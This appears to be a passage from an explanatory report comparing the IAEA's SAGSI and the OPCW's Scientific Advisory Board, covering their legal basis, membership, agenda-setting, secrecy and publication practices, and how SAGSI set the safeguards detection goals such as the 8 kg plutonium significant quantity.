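# Standing scientific advisory bodies in verification regimes: SAGSI, the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board, and the case for one in AI verification

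## How verification regimes change their methods, and where expert advice enters

A verification regime is a treaty and the organisation, rules and inspections used to check whether states comply with it. Two regimes send international inspectors to civilian industrial sites across most of the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks that states do not turn nuclear material from power stations, fuel plants and laboratories into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which opened in The Hague in 1997, checks that states destroy the chemical weapons they hold and make no new ones.

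Each organisation has a standing group of outside experts. The IAEA's is the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), which dates from 1975. The OPCW's is the Scientific Advisory Board (SAB), which first met in 1998. Both groups advise, but do not take decisions, on technical matters that the treaties leave open or that have changed since diplomats wrote the treaties.

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared the IAEA and the OPCW with three other security arrangements to inform international agreements on AI. They argued that rapid progress in AI may call for institutions that can adapt quickly and have strong technical expertise in their governing bodies.

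### What the two organisations check

The IAEA's checks are called safeguards. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept them by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. The model for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists usually cite by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

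The checks resemble an audit. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports every change to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the reports with the records at each site, count and measure the material, take samples, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. At the end of each accounting period the IAEA works out how much material it cannot account for.

An audit of this kind covers only what the state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme that ordinary inspections had missed. This led to the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and lets inspectors go beyond the declared facilities. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the model text in 1997. Goodman and Stern (2023) explain that a state must report each year on the activities listed in the protocol's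 Annex I, including the scale of operations at each location, and each quarter on its exports of the items listed in Annex II. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, counted 136 states with a protocol in force. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and could draw conclusions for 175 of them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

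The OPCW implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 member states. The Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons and obliges states to destroy existing stocks. Its Annex on Chemicals sorts controlled chemicals into three Schedules. Schedule 1 covers warfare agents such as sarin, along with close relatives that have few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial use, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. A chemical's Schedule determines how much of it a plant can handle before the state must declare the plant, and how closely inspectors then examine the site. Wasil and colleagues describe how the OPCW carries out routine inspections and investigates alleged violations through fact-finding missions and challenge inspections.

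### Who decides what

The two organisations have much the same shape, which is no accident, since the negotiators of the Convention took the IAEA as a model.

| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| All member states | General Conference: meets every year, approves the budget and amendments to the IAEA's Statute | Conference of the States Parties: the highest decision-making body, with a review of the Convention every five years |
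| A smaller council of states | Board of Governors (35 states): oversees the work, approves model agreements, rules on non-compliance | Executive Council (41 states): oversees daily business and prepares decisions for the Conference |
| Permanent staff | Secretariat, including inspectors, under a Director General | Technical Secretariat, including inspectors, under a Director-General |
| Outside experts | SAGSI | SAB |

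The two upper rows are the policy-making organs, where governments vote or agree by consensus. The staff answer to them. The IAEA's Statute places the Director General "under the authority of and subject to the control of the Board of Governors". An inspector who finds a breach reports it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board, and the Board takes it to the United Nations Security Council. At the OPCW, proposals go through several rounds of bargaining before any formal decision. The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*, an essay on a disarmament blog, describes how a proposal usually moves from talks between a few states and the secretariat to the five regional groups and then to the Executive Council, so the Conference normally sees a text the Council has already agreed on. Scientific advice that needs a decision by governments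 has to get through all of these stages.

The IAEA's Director General set up SAGSI in 1975, though no treaty required it. The comprehensive safeguards agreements were new, and the secretariat had to work out how to apply them to many countries at once. John Carlson, who chaired the group from 2001 to 2006, writes in *SAGSI* that its purpose was to ensure that the IAEA interpreted and applied safeguards effectively and without discrimination between states.

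By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention itself requires the OPCW's Director-General to establish a scientific advisory board. France proposed such a body in 1987, during the negotiations, arguing that new science could undermine the treaty's verification. The Trench recounts that the commission preparing for the treaty's entry into force worked from 1993 to 1997 without settling the board's terms of reference. The Conference of the States Parties adopted them in December 1997, and the board first met in September 1998.

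### Three layers of method

A verification method can be any parameter, procedure, technique or piece of equipment that an inspectorate uses to check compliance. How hard it is to change depends on whether it is part of the treaty text, the rules and numbers that put that text into practice, or the inspectors' set of tools.

Treaty text is the hardest to change. A comprehensive safeguards agreement binds the IAEA and one state, and both must consent to any amendment, so a general reform would require a separate negotiation with each state. After the discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear program, the IAEA secretariat sorted its proposed reforms into two groups. Part I held measures that existing agreements already allowed, such as taking environmental samples at declared facilities. Part II held measures that the IAEA wanted new legal authority for, chiefly wider declarations and access to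 more places. Governments negotiated Part II themselves, and it became the Additional Protocol. The Board created an open-ended committee for this in June 1996, and the IAEA recorded 61 states at its first meetings that July. The Board approved the model text the following year, but each state still had to conclude its own protocol. Carlson and colleagues counted five states with comprehensive agreements and nuclear facilities that had not begun to negotiate one by 2020.

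The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention made its Schedules, which are lists of chemicals, quicker to change than its main articles. Amending the main articles requires a special conference at which no state votes against the change. A change to the Schedules takes effect if the Executive Council recommends it and no state objects within a fixed period. Member states first changed the Schedules in 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1.

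The Board can amend the two annexes of the model Additional Protocol on the advice of a working group of experts, and its decision automatically updates every state's protocol. Despite this quick procedure, Annex II still reproduced a mid-1990s list of export-controlled equipment twenty-five years after the Board approved the model.

Implementation rules and parameters sit below the treaty text. INFCIRC/153 gives the objective of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", but does not specify how much is significant or how soon is timely. Inspectors need to know both to plan a visit, so the IAEA uses figures. For plutonium, the significant quantity is 8 kg, and once the plutonium has been separated from spent fuel, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within one month. SAGSI provided the guidance behind these figures, as Carlson and colleagues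 note, and states did not have to ratify them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar gaps. It exempts from declaration most mixtures that contain a "low concentration" of a Schedule 2 chemical, but it gives no percentage and leaves the guidelines to the Conference. The question is as technical as the one about plutonium, because it depends on how easily someone could recover the chemical from the mixture. But governments must approve the answer at the OPCW, whereas the IAEA secretariat could adopt its figures on expert advice. Outside experts can therefore influence how such gaps are filled more directly at the IAEA than at the OPCW.

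Techniques and equipment change most easily. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to take full account of technological developments and allows, besides the methods it lists, "other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible". Wording like this allowed the IAEA to develop instruments that confirm spent reactor fuel is still in its pond by observing its faint blue Cherenkov glow, without asking governments for a new mandate. However, IAEA inspectors can install their own equipment in a plant only if the state has agreed to it in the Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed annexes that the IAEA and the state can revise without amending the agreement. OPCW inspectors use portable gas chromatograph–mass spectrometers, which separate a sample into its components and identify them. The Convention requires the Conference to approve a list of such equipment, so governments also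 have a say in what OPCW inspectors can use.

### Why the middle layer matters most to experts

Outside experts can contribute most to the middle layer, the rules and parameters. States negotiate treaty text through delegations that include their own scientists, so an expert group can at best supply ideas. For equipment, the secretariats have other sources of help. Carlson and colleagues mention that member states' support programmes, a network of national laboratories and specialist meetings all contributed to the IAEA's instruments and inspection procedures. Setting a parameter such as the 8 kg figure takes technical judgement, and because the same figure applies to every country, governments also need to trust its source.

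SAGSI's remit fits this description. Its terms of reference, as Carlson reports them, begin with advice on the "technical objectives and implementation parameters" of safeguards. *The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation* (2014), an abstract for an IAEA symposium, describes the group as most important when implementation is changing substantially. It gives the example of writing the Safeguards Criteria, the detailed rules for how often and how intensively the IAEA inspected each type of facility. Both accounts come from people with reason to think well of the group, but they agree with the documents on what it worked on.

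The boundary is less clear than the three layers suggest. SAGSI recommended some of the ideas that went into the Additional Protocol, and the OPCW's board has a formal role in the five-yearly reviews of the Convention, where states can take up any part of the treaty. Governments also dispute which layer a change belongs to. The clearest case is the State-level concept, under which the IAEA plans its checks around a country as a whole and its circumstances, instead of applying one routine to every facility of a given type. The secretariat treated this as a matter of implementation. In the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the Director General said the concept fell within the existing legal framework and created no new rights or obligations, and asked the Board only to take note.

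Several states had objected in 2012 that the secretariat had not explained the concept properly or sought the Board's formal approval, and some feared that judgements about individual countries would become political. The secretariat held six technical meetings with member states in the first seven months of 2014. That year the General Conference adopted a resolution requiring the IAEA to keep strictly to existing safeguards agreements and to consult the states concerned. The concept survived, but the episode shows a drawback of working in the middle layer. A secretariat can change its methods there without a vote, and governments that discover the change late may contest it as if it were a new treaty.

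### How to tell whether advice had any effect

An advisory channel is the route from a technical question, through outside experts, to a decision and a change in practice. It has four stages. First, someone puts a question to the experts. The secretariat supplies much of SAGSI's agenda, for instance, though the group also takes up subjects on its own initiative. Second, the experts deliberate. Third, they deliver advice. Who receives it matters, because a government that never sees a recommendation cannot ask what happened to it. Fourth, the advice may or may not change practice.

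A change that follows advice may have other causes. To credit an expert group with influence, one has to know exactly what changed, who else was proposing it, and whether it would have happened anyway. The last question rarely has a firm answer, but one can usually tell whether other people had strong reasons to act.

Integrated safeguards are a combined set of checks for states that have both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. Once the IAEA has concluded that such a state has no undeclared nuclear activities, it can reduce some of its routine inspections. This change in practice is well documented. Carlson writes that the concept originated with SAGSI. The 2020 paper, which he co-wrote, says that the IAEA developed it and refers to a report by the Director General to the Board in March 2000. The two accounts are compatible, since an organisation can develop an idea that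 its advisers gave it. But the IAEA had a strong motive of its own, because without some such scheme its inspectors would have had to carry out both the old checks and the new ones in full. SAGSI may well have had the idea first, but the IAEA would probably have arrived at something similar without SAGSI.

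## Mandate, members and reporting rules of the two advisory bodies

The members of SAGSI and of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board serve as individuals, and both groups report to the head of the organisation they advise. Their other rules mostly differ, and the differences affect which questions the experts may take up, how openly they can disagree, and whether governments read what they write. The OPCW publishes its board's rules in full, but the IAEA publishes very little about SAGSI, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who have served on it.

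### SAGSI's members and tasks

According to Carlson, member states nominate recognised experts in safeguards for SAGSI, and the Director General selects from among them with an eye to regional balance. Each member's government must consent. Members serve for three years, and the Director General can renew them, apparently without limit. The group began with 10 members and had 17 when Carlson wrote, after his own chairmanship had ended in 2006. *Partnerships*, from the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO), gives a more recent figure of 16 members from 16 countries. The IAEA's *SAGSI on Nucleus* gives a maximum of 20.

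Members do not represent their governments, but many work for them or close to them. Carlson writes that nominees usually belong to the safeguards establishment in their own countries, and that their views carry weight for that reason. Carlson himself headed ASNO from 1989 to 2010, according to *John Carlson*, an author profile in The National Interest, and all his years as SAGSI's chair fell within that period. Australia had set up ASNO's predecessor in 1974 to implement its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, according to ASNO's timeline of its history. Carlson therefore ran a national authority that had to comply with the IAEA's methods while he chaired the group that reviewed them.

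This closeness to governments helps the IAEA. Members have experience of being inspected, and they can tell the secretariat which proposals governments are likely to refuse. Carlson calls the group a "reality check" on what member states will accept. But a national safeguards authority also has an interest in how often inspectors come and how much they ask to see. Outsiders cannot tell whether that interest influences a member's advice, and neither Carlson's paper nor the IAEA's page mentions any rule on conflicts of interest.

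SAGSI's terms of reference, as Carlson summarises them, include three tasks. The group advises on the technical objectives and implementation parameters of safeguards, particularly whether they remain valid as technical, legal and political circumstances change. It can therefore reassess figures it helped to set, such as the 8 kg figure for plutonium. It also recommends ways to make specific safeguards practices more effective and efficient within available resources, and advises on the technical side of new kinds of verification mission that involve nuclear material.

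Carlson's own list of the group's functions is wider. It includes independent review of the secretariat's plans, peer review of specific proposals, anticipating future problems as a think tank would, and building support among governments for IAEA proposals. The last function fits poorly with the first, because a group that helps win governments over to a proposal is not well placed to review it independently.

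The Director General approves SAGSI's agenda, but the group has also proposed topics itself, including a study of "infrequent intensive verification", under which inspectors would replace some routine inspections with occasional, unpredictable and very thorough ones. The full group meets twice a year. Smaller working groups meet in between, sometimes for a week or more. Carlson considers these long sessions one of SAGSI's particular advantages, because the participants do not face the daily demands placed on IAEA staff.

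### What is public about SAGSI's recent work

ASNO gives the fullest recent account of SAGSI's work. According to its page, SAGSI completed a significant report in 2022 with 12 recommendations for strengthening safeguards, and also made recommendations on evaluating their effectiveness, drawing safeguards conclusions, and managing knowledge and assets. ASNO does not reproduce the recommendations. One ASNO official's appointment to SAGSI ran to the end of 2024.

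Less information is public for 2025. The IAEA's notice *Technical Meeting of the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation Working Group* gives the meeting's place and dates (Vienna, 13 to 17 October) and an event code, but no agenda or outcome. No similar notice is readily available for 2026.

The IAEA's web page on the group does not list the current chair or members, and only members can open the group's document site. Robert Floyd, another Australian, was chair in 2014, when he wrote the symposium abstract *The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation*. The web page also omits the terms of reference, so it is unclear whether the IAEA has revised the version that Carlson summarised.

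All this makes SAGSI's influence hard to trace. In the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the Director General describes a revised procedure for planning safeguards state by state. He credits experts from 13 countries and the European Commission with helping to define a model of an undeclared nuclear facility, and mentions informal consultations with 25 members of the Board. His account of the procedure does not mention SAGSI. The group may have had no part in the work, or it may have advised on it in a confidential report, and readers cannot tell which. SAGSI also made recommendations on asset management, and the Director General reports a good deal of activity in that area, again without mentioning the group.

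### The OPCW board's legal basis and members

The Scientific Advisory Board has a firmer legal basis than SAGSI. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sets up the OPCW, also provides for the board. Paragraph 21(h) requires the Conference of the States Parties to direct the Director-General to establish it. Paragraph 45 makes the Director-General responsible for its organisation and functioning, and lets him create temporary groups of experts to work on a specific subject by a deadline.

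The OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011) contains the board's terms of reference and its rules of procedure, which give further detail. The Conference amended the 1997 terms of reference in December 2004. The rules of procedure come from the Director-General, who presented them to the Executive Council in October 1998. He had to notify the Council but did not need its approval. Governments therefore control the board's mandate, and the Director-General controls most of its procedure.

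It was difficult from the start to decide whom the board should serve. The Trench recounts that France defended its proposal in 1989 by appealing to the universal nature of science and spoke of an objective assessment of new developments. Kathleen Lawand, a legal officer in the OPCW's first year, noted that the board's independence from governments and the policy-making organs became an issue later, when states had to write its terms. The negotiators had deliberately left the division of responsibilities vague so that each delegation could read the text in its own way.

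Under the terms that states finally agreed, the board enables the Director-General to give specialised advice to the Conference, the Council or individual states. Board members can communicate formally with states only through the secretariat, and any other formal communication needs the Director-General's prior approval.

Each member state may nominate one or more candidates for the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board, and the Director-General appoints 25 of them after consulting governments. Under the board's terms of reference, members should be "eminent persons" from research institutions, universities, the chemical industry, and defence and military organisations. The membership should also cover a spread of scientific fields, be fairly distributed between regions, and balance research, development and applications. This is a wider pool than SAGSI's. People who already know how the Convention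 works are preferred, but this knowledge is not required, so a university chemist with no experience of inspections can serve.

Members of the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board serve three-year terms and can serve two consecutively. The Conference adopted a separate decision on terms of office in December 2009, and the 2011 edition still gives these limits. SAGSI has no known limit, and a succession of Australian safeguards officials has held a seat on it continuously since 1979. A limit brings in people who know recent science, but it also means the board regularly loses members who remember what happened to earlier advice.

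The board's written rules on conflicts of interest require members to tell the Director-General immediately about any activity that could affect their impartiality, or the appearance of it, and to report such activities by colleagues. The Director-General passes a member's disclosure on to the rest of the board and can then ask the member to give up the activity or stop taking part in the board's work. Much depends on his judgement because the rules contain no list of disqualifying jobs, which would be hard to write for a body that deliberately recruits from chemical companies and defence laboratories. He can also dismiss a member for just cause, such as a breach of confidentiality, but must give the board his reasons in writing.

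Members must also disclose each year who paid for them to attend ad hoc meetings and working groups. According to The Trench, the Conference's 1997 decision funded the annual meeting from the OPCW's budget and allowed additional meetings only if they cost the organisation nothing. The OPCW's public list of the board's documents, *Scientific Advisory Board*, shows calls for voluntary contributions to a trust fund in five different years between 2015 and 2022. Dependence on donors could give some states more influence over which subjects receive a full study. The disclosure rule gives the Director-General a record of who paid but does not make that record public.

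### Which questions the board may take up

Paragraph 2 of the terms of reference gives the board seven functions, lettered (a) to (g):

- (a) to assess developments in relevant science and technology and report them to the Director-General;
- (b) to advise, as necessary, on changes to the Annex on Chemicals that states propose;
- (c) to coordinate the temporary working groups;
- (d) to advise the secretariat on scientific and technological matters when it asks;
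- (e) to assess the merit of a present or proposed verification methodology, when the Director-General asks;
- (f) to advise the Conference in its reviews of the Convention, when the Conference directs;
- (g) to assess and report on emerging technologies and new equipment that could help verification.

Function 2(e), assessing the secretariat's methods, is the closest to the inspectors' daily work, but the board can perform it only at the Director-General's request. If several members believe that a sampling procedure is out of date, or that the secretariat uses a poor formula to choose which plants to inspect, the terms do not authorise them to start an assessment. The Director-General also heads the staff who use these methods, so he decides whether outside experts will assess methods for which he is responsible.

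The limit is less strict than it looks, because functions 2(a) and 2(g) carry no such condition. The board can report on its own initiative that a new instrument detects certain chemicals better than older ones, and governments can draw their own conclusions about current practice. It can also suggest that the Director-General ask for a wider study. A temporary working group on verification, which only he could establish, reported in June 2015. But the board must then either hint at its assessment or rely on the Director-General to ask for one, and he has a reason not to ask if he expects the result to embarrass his inspectors.

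At least in Carlson's summary, SAGSI's terms do not require a special request before it can judge a method. Its main job is to review the parameters and practices of safeguards. The Director General approves the agenda, so he could still keep a subject off it. Even so, SAGSI has a broader mandate to examine verification methods than the OPCW board, although its legal basis is weaker.

The OPCW board has more control over its agenda. The chair, whom the members elect each year by consensus, drafts a provisional agenda in consultation with the Director-General. The members then adopt it and may defer, delete or amend items. The Director-General can add any item that falls within the terms of reference.

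The members cannot call a meeting themselves, however. The terms provide for one meeting a year in The Hague, timed so that the board reports before the annual Conference. Only the Director-General can call others, on his own initiative or at the request of the Council or the Conference. He has sometimes done so. The OPCW lists three session reports each for 2021 and 2022, and one a year from 2023 to 2025.

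### From closed meetings to published reports

Both groups deliberate in private. The OPCW board and its working groups meet in closed session under Rule 9 of the rules of procedure. Observers need the Director-General's prior written approval. Members sign individual secrecy agreements. When they handle confidential information, only staff the Director-General has specifically cleared may support the meeting.

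Under Rule 6, the board adopts its report by consensus and develops its conclusions and recommendations through a consensus process. If members cannot agree on the conclusions and recommendations, the report must reflect any minority views "as appropriate", which gives a majority some room to leave out a dissenting opinion. A dissenting member can still cite the rule, and no equivalent rule for SAGSI is public.

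Reports by temporary working groups have stronger protection. A group sends its report to the board's chair, with a copy to the Director-General. The board reviews the report and forwards any comments to the Director-General, but it must attach the report "without modification" to its own annual report. Readers can therefore see what the specialists concluded, even where the full board disagreed. Without this rule, the board's 25 members could easily soften an awkward finding to reach consensus.

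The board formally reports to the Director-General, just as SAGSI does, and neither the terms nor the rules require him to publish its reports or respond to them. The OPCW has nonetheless published them from the start. It issued the report of the board's first session, in October 1998, as a document for the third session of the Conference. Its list now includes the reports of all 39 sessions up to April 2025, along with working-group reports, the latest of which, on artificial intelligence, dates from March 2026.

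The Director-General has often replied in writing as well, in notes to the Executive Council. The list contains replies to nine session reports between 2012 and 2023 and to the board's report for the 2018 review of the Convention. The replies to the session reports came between about four weeks and a little over three months after the reports. Governments can therefore compare each recommendation with the Director-General's response, but they cannot do this for SAGSI's advice because they do not see its recommendations.

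The replies have become less regular. For every session from the eighteenth, in 2012, to the twenty-eighth, in 2019, the list includes either a reply or a note by the Director-General on the impact of scientific developments, published within weeks of the session report. For the eleven sessions since, it includes two replies, the latest from September 2023. The list may be incomplete, and the chair has also briefed governments in person. The rules do not require the Director-General to reply in writing.

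### The argument over SAGSI's secrecy

SAGSI's reports go only to the Director General and the secretariat. Carlson describes withholding them from member states, including the Board of Governors, as a long-standing secretariat policy. The Board used to receive regular outlines of the group's agenda and work, but the IAEA discontinued them in 1989 as part of broader changes. Carlson regrets the group's limited visibility and suggests that the IAEA consider reviving the outlines. But he writes of the policy of withholding the reports that "maybe this is just as well", because the Board had become increasingly politicised and its committee on safeguards and verification found it difficult to make progress.

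These two opinions are fairly easy to reconcile because they concern different documents. A government that read a draft recommendation to treat some states differently from others could attack it before the secretariat had worked out the details, and could also pressure its own national in the group. Both dangers are less serious with a short outline of the subjects under discussion. Carlson's argument about politics supports withholding SAGSI's recommendations, at least for a time, but gives little reason to hide the agenda.

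Some states know more than others under the present arrangement. Carlson writes that SAGSI membership helped Australia follow current safeguards issues, direct its technical assistance to the IAEA, and have more confidence in the system. He acknowledges that only states with a national in the group get this benefit. SAGSI has at most 20 seats, so about nine in ten of the states under safeguards have no member. Members presumably keep the reports confidential, but they still go home with a good idea of how the secretariat is thinking.

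The secrecy has probably hurt the secretariat too. In 2012 several governments complained that it had not properly explained the State-level concept. SAGSI had long urged the IAEA to take state-specific factors into account, but most of those governments had no access to that advice. Publishing it might not have prevented the dispute, since some governments objected to the idea itself, but it would have made it harder to claim that the idea had no earlier basis.

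Security is another possible reason for secrecy, since a frank report on weaknesses in safeguards could help a state evade them. That justifies withholding parts of a report, but the IAEA publishes a fair amount about its methods. In the 2025 safeguards report, the Director General explains that the secretariat sorts the possible routes to a nuclear weapon by how long a state would need to complete them. The shortest category is two years or less, and shorter routes receive more frequent and intensive checks. He does not give the performance targets for individual states. The IAEA could similarly publish the general advice in a SAGSI report and withhold the sensitive figures.

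The IAEA can also publish the recommendations and opinions of another of its expert groups, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), if the Director General agrees. INSAG advises the Director General on nuclear and radiation safety. Its rules are public, in the IAEA's *Terms of Reference* of June 2022. It has up to 18 members, whom the Director General appoints for four years and who serve in a personal capacity. INSAG sets its own working procedures and decides the mandate and membership of its task groups. The chair can speak for INSAG to the media and the public if the IAEA and the group agree.

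In practice the IAEA does publish INSAG's reports. The numbered series includes the 1992 reassessment of the Chernobyl accident, and it had reached INSAG-28, on small modular reactors, by the time the IAEA (2025) reported to the General Conference on its safety work. The IAEA is also more open about its Standing Advisory Group on Nuclear Energy, which advises on nuclear power and related programmes. The IAEA's *Standing Advisory Group on Nuclear Energy Meets* is a news report on one of the group's meetings and the subjects its members reviewed.

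The IAEA publishes INSAG's expert advice without much difficulty, but that does not mean publishing SAGSI's would be harmless. Operators and regulators everywhere want to avoid accidents, and they have to read INSAG's advice to use it. Advice on safeguards is partly about how to catch a government that cheats, and such a government could read it.

The OPCW's board is a closer parallel, because it too advises an inspectorate that has to detect cheating, and the OPCW has published its reports for more than 25 years, including one on verification. The match is imperfect, since much of the board's advice concerns chemistry and equipment, whereas SAGSI has helped to decide how often inspectors visit. Experts may also write more frankly when governments will not read their reports, but nobody outside the IAEA can test this while SAGSI's reports remain closed.

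The head of the parent organisation decides what each of the three groups can publish. INSAG needs the agreement of the IAEA Director General, SAGSI reports only to him and his staff, and the OPCW board needs the OPCW Director-General's approval for formal communications outside the organisation. The OPCW's openness therefore depends on the choices of successive Directors-General and on governments having come to expect it.

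### The two sets of rules compared

The entries for SAGSI rely mainly on Carlson's account and the IAEA's web page, so some of them may be out of date.

| | SAGSI (IAEA) | Scientific Advisory Board (OPCW) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Decision of the Director General, 1975 | Article VIII of the Convention; terms of reference adopted by the Conference in 1997 and amended in 2004 |
| Who appoints | Director General, from member states' nominees, with their governments' consent | Director-General, from member states' nominees, after consulting governments |
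| Size | Up to 20; 16 at ASNO's last count | 25 |
| Terms | Three years, renewable at the Director General's discretion | Three years, with two consecutive terms allowed |
| Who sets the agenda | Director General approves it; much of it comes from the secretariat | Chair drafts it with the Director-General; members adopt it; Director-General can add items |
| Power of initiative | Can propose its own subjects, including verification methods | Can report on new science and equipment; can assess a verification methodology only if the Director-General asks |
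| Consensus and minority views | Not public | Consensus; report reflects minority views "as appropriate"; working-group reports attached unmodified |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | None public | Disclosure to the Director-General, who informs the board and can ask a member to step aside |
| Who receives reports | Director General and secretariat | Director-General; in practice also governments |
| Publication | None; regular outlines to the Board ended in 1989 | Reports published since 1998, though no rule requires it; written replies from the Director-General to some of them |

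## How SAGSI turned treaty language into detection goals

Outsiders can follow one piece of SAGSI's early advice in some detail because the IAEA published the resulting figures and its reasons for them. The advice concerned paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153, which sets out the objective of safeguards but leaves "timely" and "significant" undefined. The paragraph also says that safeguards should deter diversion, a state's secret removal of material from its declared civilian stock, "by the risk of early detection". SAGSI therefore had to consider how likely detection should be, as well as how many kilograms of missing material inspectors should aim to detect and within how many weeks.

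### Four terms that needed numbers

SAGSI worked on the problem for several years, according to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Thomas Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council in the United States, follows an earlier account by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The group picked out four quantities that paragraph 28 states or implies:

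- significant quantity: the approximate amount of material from which the making of one nuclear explosive cannot be excluded;
- detection time: the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection;
- detection probability: the chance that inspectors will notice a diversion of that size;
- false-alarm probability: the chance that they will suspect a diversion when none has happened.

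SAGSI had to include false alarms, which paragraph 28 does not mention, because every measurement has some error. A test sensitive enough to catch a small loss will sometimes wrongly implicate an honest state.

In 1977 SAGSI submitted values to the IAEA's Director of Safeguards as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms. *IAEA Safeguards: Aims, Limitations, Achievements* (IAEA, 1983), a booklet, calls the four numbers together "detection goals". The secretariat presented them to the Board of Governors in its report on safeguards for 1977. The booklet mentions no vote, and it says the values "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms", so policy had to play a part in choosing them.

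The table gives the quantities, SAGSI's estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts, and the detection times in the 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, as Cochran quotes them.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time (1983) | Detection time (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days, as metal | One month |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days, as metal | One month |
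| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg | One to three months | Three months |
| Natural uranium, or uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | About one year | One year |

For the two probabilities, the IAEA aimed at a 90 to 95% chance of detection and a false-alarm rate below 5%.

### Where the numbers came from

The weights are older than SAGSI. The IAEA took its "threshold amounts" from an October 1967 United Nations report on the effects of nuclear weapons. These are the amounts a state would need to make one device, including material unavoidably lost in manufacturing. They are therefore larger than the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain an explosive chain reaction.

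The threshold amounts are based on nearly ideal weapon material, such as plutonium with more than 95% plutonium-239. Civilian plants handle many poorer mixtures, but the IAEA applied the same amounts to almost all plutonium, and to the uranium-235 in any uranium enriched to at least 20%. This simplified the rules and erred on the side of caution, since poorer material is generally harder to use in a weapon.

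A state would have to enrich low-enriched uranium further, raising its share of uranium-235, before using it in a weapon. The booklet does not derive the 75 kg figure, which corresponds to about 10 tonnes of natural uranium. A table of enrichment requirements in Cochran's paper allows a rough check. To produce 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, a state would need about 5 tonnes of natural uranium if its plant left little uranium-235 in the waste, or about 11 tonnes if it left twice as much. The 10-tonne figure is therefore close to what a fairly wasteful plant would need.

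SAGSI's own reasoning is easier to see in the detection times, which it based on conversion time. Conversion time assumes that a state has already made the non-nuclear parts of the weapon and set up the workshops, and lacks only the nuclear material. SAGSI advised that the detection time should be of the same order of magnitude as the conversion time, and the IAEA took this to mean a factor of one to three. In 1983, the IAEA set its inspection goal for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium at two to three weeks, the upper end of the range SAGSI recommended.

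The probabilities rest on judgement. The IAEA thought the chance of detection had to be high enough to deter a government and reassure its neighbours, but nobody could know how a particular government would weigh the risk. The IAEA used the 5% figure for false alarms only to work out how many samples inspectors should take. It expected the real rate to be far lower, because inspectors would investigate an anomaly before anyone drew a conclusion from it.

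The IAEA then derived an inspection goal for each facility from the detection goals, adjusted for what was practicable there. Detecting a loss is simple at a reactor, because inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. An assembly at an ordinary power reactor contains at most about half a significant quantity of plutonium, so inspectors who find one missing have detected a loss well below the goal. Detection is much harder at plants that handle powders, liquids and gases, because inspectors have to measure the material instead of counting it.

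### Why 8 kg is out of reach at a large plant

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. At the end of an accounting period, its operator adds what came in to the opening stock, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with what is actually there. The difference, called material unaccounted for, is rarely zero even when nobody has taken anything.

Suppose that in honest years the difference scatters around zero in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A false-alarm rate of 5% means that inspectors raise an alarm only when the difference exceeds 1.645σ, since 5% of a bell curve lies above that point. If a state removes an amount L, the curve shifts and centres on L. For the alarm to go off 95% of the time, L has to lie a further 1.645σ above the alarm level. The smallest loss that inspectors can detect with these probabilities is therefore

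L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ.

For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, σ is 80 kg and L is about 263 kg, or some 33 significant quantities. Miller made this calculation in 1990 for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed for 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives Miller's result as 246 kg, which implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg at the same 1% error.

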